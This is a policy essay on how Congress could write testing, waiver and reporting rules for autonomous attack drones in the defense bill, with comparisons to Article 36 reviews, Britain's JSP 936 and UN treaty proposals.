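The wartime passage is worse than the directive's waiver because a commander could rely on the passage without asking anyone, while the waiver at least requires a named official to sign.

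The framework pairs its tests with a central record of incidents, modeled on aviation safety reporting. Units would have to report any case where a weapon selected a wrong target, even if it never fired, which would give testers many more mistakes to learn from. In the same section, the committee bans AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, unless another statute allows it.

Using both test requirements and bans makes sense. Testers can stage thousands of drone attacks, but they can't stage a representative sample of nuclear crises, and one false launch would be intolerable. The military also gives up little under a nuclear ban, since it has said it wants humans to keep the launch decision. The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to pick nuclear targets.

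### The final defense bill

The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the fiscal 2027 bill on December 8 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Neither chamber had passed it yet, so none of these proposals was law.

Some testing provisions did survive. Besides the sections on the operational test office, the U.S. House of Representatives' print includes regional test hubs, test and training corridors for small drones, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. It also has a section on testing low-cost weapons, with the same title as one in the Senate draft. These provisions all come from the part of the bill on research and testing, so they don't show what happened to the Senate's framework for autonomous weapons, which came much later in the draft, among the sections on AI.

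### Writing the clause for one drone

Suppose Congress wanted a rule for the small attack drone, and a first draft read:

> The drone shall be adequately tested before fielding.

The Army could stage ten attacks, call them adequate and send the drone to war. Congress can prevent that by stating a limit and how sure testers must be that the drone meets it:

> No unit may let the drone choose its own targets until trials show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its attacks are false engagements.

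This requires about 3,000 clean trial attacks, which would take five months on a busy range. If every trial destroyed a $2,000 drone, the lost drones would cost $6 million, or 3% of the price of 100,000 drones.

The maker could still keep retaking the test. A drone exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on any one attempt, but a 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, chance of passing at least once in five. Requiring 99% confidence each time would bring that back down to about 5%, but each attempt would need about 4,600 clean trials. A rule that the maker must find and fix a fault before trying again would need fewer trials, though it would sometimes delay a good drone that had only been unlucky.

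The limit also means little without an operating envelope:

> This approval covers only the terrain, weather, targets, civilian traffic and enemy countermeasures used in the trials. Under any other conditions, an operator must approve each attack.

Requiring separate evidence for desert, forest and towns would triple the number of trials. The list of approved conditions would also be useful to an enemy, so Congress would probably let the Pentagon keep it secret.

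The last sentence makes the rule easier to accept. Outside its envelope, the drone loses its autonomy but stays in service, whereas the cluster munition deadline that the Pentagon dropped would have removed weapons from service altogether. Heavy jamming would still ground the drone wherever testers hadn't approved it to attack autonomously.

Someone has to judge the trials, and it shouldn't be the service that ordered the drones:

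> The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the test plan and certify the result. The drone program must pay for this work.

The Director's reduced staff could take so long to certify weapons that programs began routinely asking for waivers. Charging a $200 million drone program 1% of its budget would raise $2 million, enough to hire ten more analysts at $200,000 each, but would leave less money for the drones. The President could also still remove a Director who refused to certify them.

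The next gap opens when the software changes. Kelly's bill would require new tests after any "significant" update, but a program manager in a hurry may find very few updates significant. Congress could avoid the argument by tying each approval to a version:

> Approval covers one version of the targeting software. It ends if units record four false engagements in a block of 1,000 attacks.

A drone at the limit would reach four in a given block only about 2% of the time. One that had deteriorated to 5 in 1,000 would do so about 74% of the time, so the trigger would catch most drones that had become this bad while recalling few that still met the limit. The trigger works only if somebody can check what the drones hit.

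Units could keep flying the approved version while testers tried the next, but at five months per test, their software would always be some months out of date. An enemy that changed its decoys every few weeks would benefit from the delay. Congress could allow a shorter test for small updates, but it would provide weaker evidence.

### A waiver that runs out

A rule with no waiver may not survive its first emergency. Congress could allow one and make it expensive to keep:

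> Only the Defense Secretary may waive this section, and only in writing and for a named operation. The waiver ends after 90 days or 1,000 attacks, whichever comes first, unless Congress extends it by joint resolution. No other law permits a waiver unless that law names this section.

The limit on attacks matters more than the 90-day limit. An army making 100,000 attacks a month could make 300,000 before the waiver ran out. If the untested drone hit the wrong target in 20 of every 1,000 attacks, that would be 6,000 wrong targets, compared with 20 under the cap of 1,000 attacks.

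An expiry date also means a waiver ends if Congress does nothing, so the people who want to keep it have to get it renewed. If a waiver instead lasted until Congress passed a measure to end it, the President could veto the measure, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

The final sentence of the clause would close the kind of loophole that let President Biden send cluster munitions to Ukraine despite the export limit. But no wording can prevent a later Congress from repealing the whole clause.

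Gillibrand's bill shows how an extension might work. The committee in each chamber would have 20 days to act on the resolution before losing control of it, and the Senate could debate it for at most ten hours. Approval would last three years, and to renew it the Defense Secretary would have to certify that the weapon had stayed within its approved limits.

But the bill doesn't guarantee a quick floor vote in the House, so a brigade could lose a useful weapon mid-battle because House leaders were too busy to schedule a vote. Congress would also need to know about the waiver in time. For other high-risk AI, the bill lets the Pentagon notify Congress up to 48 hours after deployment in extraordinary circumstances, and the same rule would suit the drone.

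The public needs a way to find out whether the rule is working:

> Within six months of each test or waiver, the Director shall publish the number of trials, the number of false engagements and the number of waivers in force.

None of the four proposals requires this. Kelly's bill would make testing benchmarks public but keep the briefings on incidents classified. An enemy could use even bare totals to estimate how easy the drone is to fool. The delay reduces that risk, and the Pentagon could also keep the circumstances of each failure secret. Publishing failed tests would also embarrass the manufacturer, which is part of the purpose.

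The Pentagon might ignore the clause, and Congress would then have to withhold money. Congress already does this for smaller matters. The Senate draft has two sections limiting travel funds for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Barring payments for new drones until the Director certified them would get more attention, but it could also deprive a factory of income when the Army would need that factory later.

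### Mixed designs abroad

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to check whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This requirement applies from the earliest study of a weapon through its adoption. The check is a procedure, like a test, but its standard comes from prohibitions, such as the one on attacking civilians.

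A lawyer reviewing the drone would need the testers' data to judge whether it can tell soldiers from civilians, since that is largely a question of performance. But Article 36 sets no maximum error rate, and each country reviews its own weapons and may keep the results secret.

The requirement to review new weapons in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions resists waiver because it has no exception for emergencies, and a country that leaves the protocol during a war stays bound until the war ends. The United States never ratified the protocol, so its legal reviews rest on Pentagon policy.

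Britain, which is a party, has added an internal rulebook for military AI, JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. It covers everything from office software to weapons. It turns five ethical principles, including reliability and human responsibility, into duties for named officials, who must assess a system's risks and see that it is tested throughout its life. British policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets.

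That phrase is about as vague as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". JSP 936 makes it easier to find out who approved a system, but it has the same weakness as Directive 3000.09, because the ministry can rewrite it without a vote in Parliament.

At the United Nations, many governments favor a two-tier treaty. It would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the others, for instance by limiting their targets and where and how long they may operate. A test requirement would fit into the rules for the weapons that remain legal.

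If the treaty relied on tests, a drone that was banned because it couldn't distinguish a soldier from a farmer might become legal once it improved. A separate ban on weapons that target people, like the one the Red Cross proposes, would prevent that.

The review conference in Geneva in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, so the two-tier approach remains a proposal. The forum works by consensus, so any one country can block a mandate. Supporters could go to the General Assembly, where 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024, or start separate talks, as happened with cluster munitions. Either way, they could finish a treaty without the United States and Russia, but it would not bind those two countries.

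### The case against a number in the law

The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends that Congress use the annual defense bill to protect safety, ethics and legal obligations. But statutes change more slowly than the technology, so a false-engagement limit of 1 in 1,000 may be demanding today and lax in five years. If engineers could reach 1 in 100,000 by then, the law would allow a hundred times as many false engagements as necessary.

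The committee text deals with this by describing itself as temporary, "until the governed technologies mature", but it does not specify who decides when that has happened. Schiff's bill instead ties the Pentagon to its AI ethical principles as they stood on January 1, 2025. This would stop officials from weakening the principles, but any improvement would lack the force of law until Congress acted.

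A limit that can only be lowered would be better than either. Congress could set it at 1 in 1,000 and let the Director lower it as weapons improve, but raising it would take a new law. The Director would have to give manufacturers time to adjust to each change so that they know what to build.

The more serious objection is that people can come to treat a limit as permission. An officer who might have held back an unreliable drone could decide that a certified one needs no further thought. Lawyers might treat a death as acceptable because the drone was within its limit that month. A government could describe every false engagement within the limit as normal.

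The law of war requires commanders to take precautions in each attack, however well a weapon performs on average. The clause should therefore state that certification doesn't make any particular attack lawful. That would help in court, but probably less on the battlefield, where an officer has seconds to decide and knows the drone has been certified.

The Pentagon already accepts some rate of error when it fields a weapon, so refusing to set a number doesn't avoid the problem. It only means the Pentagon doesn't have to tell anyone what the rate is. Writing the number down at least gives people who think it is too high a specific figure to oppose.
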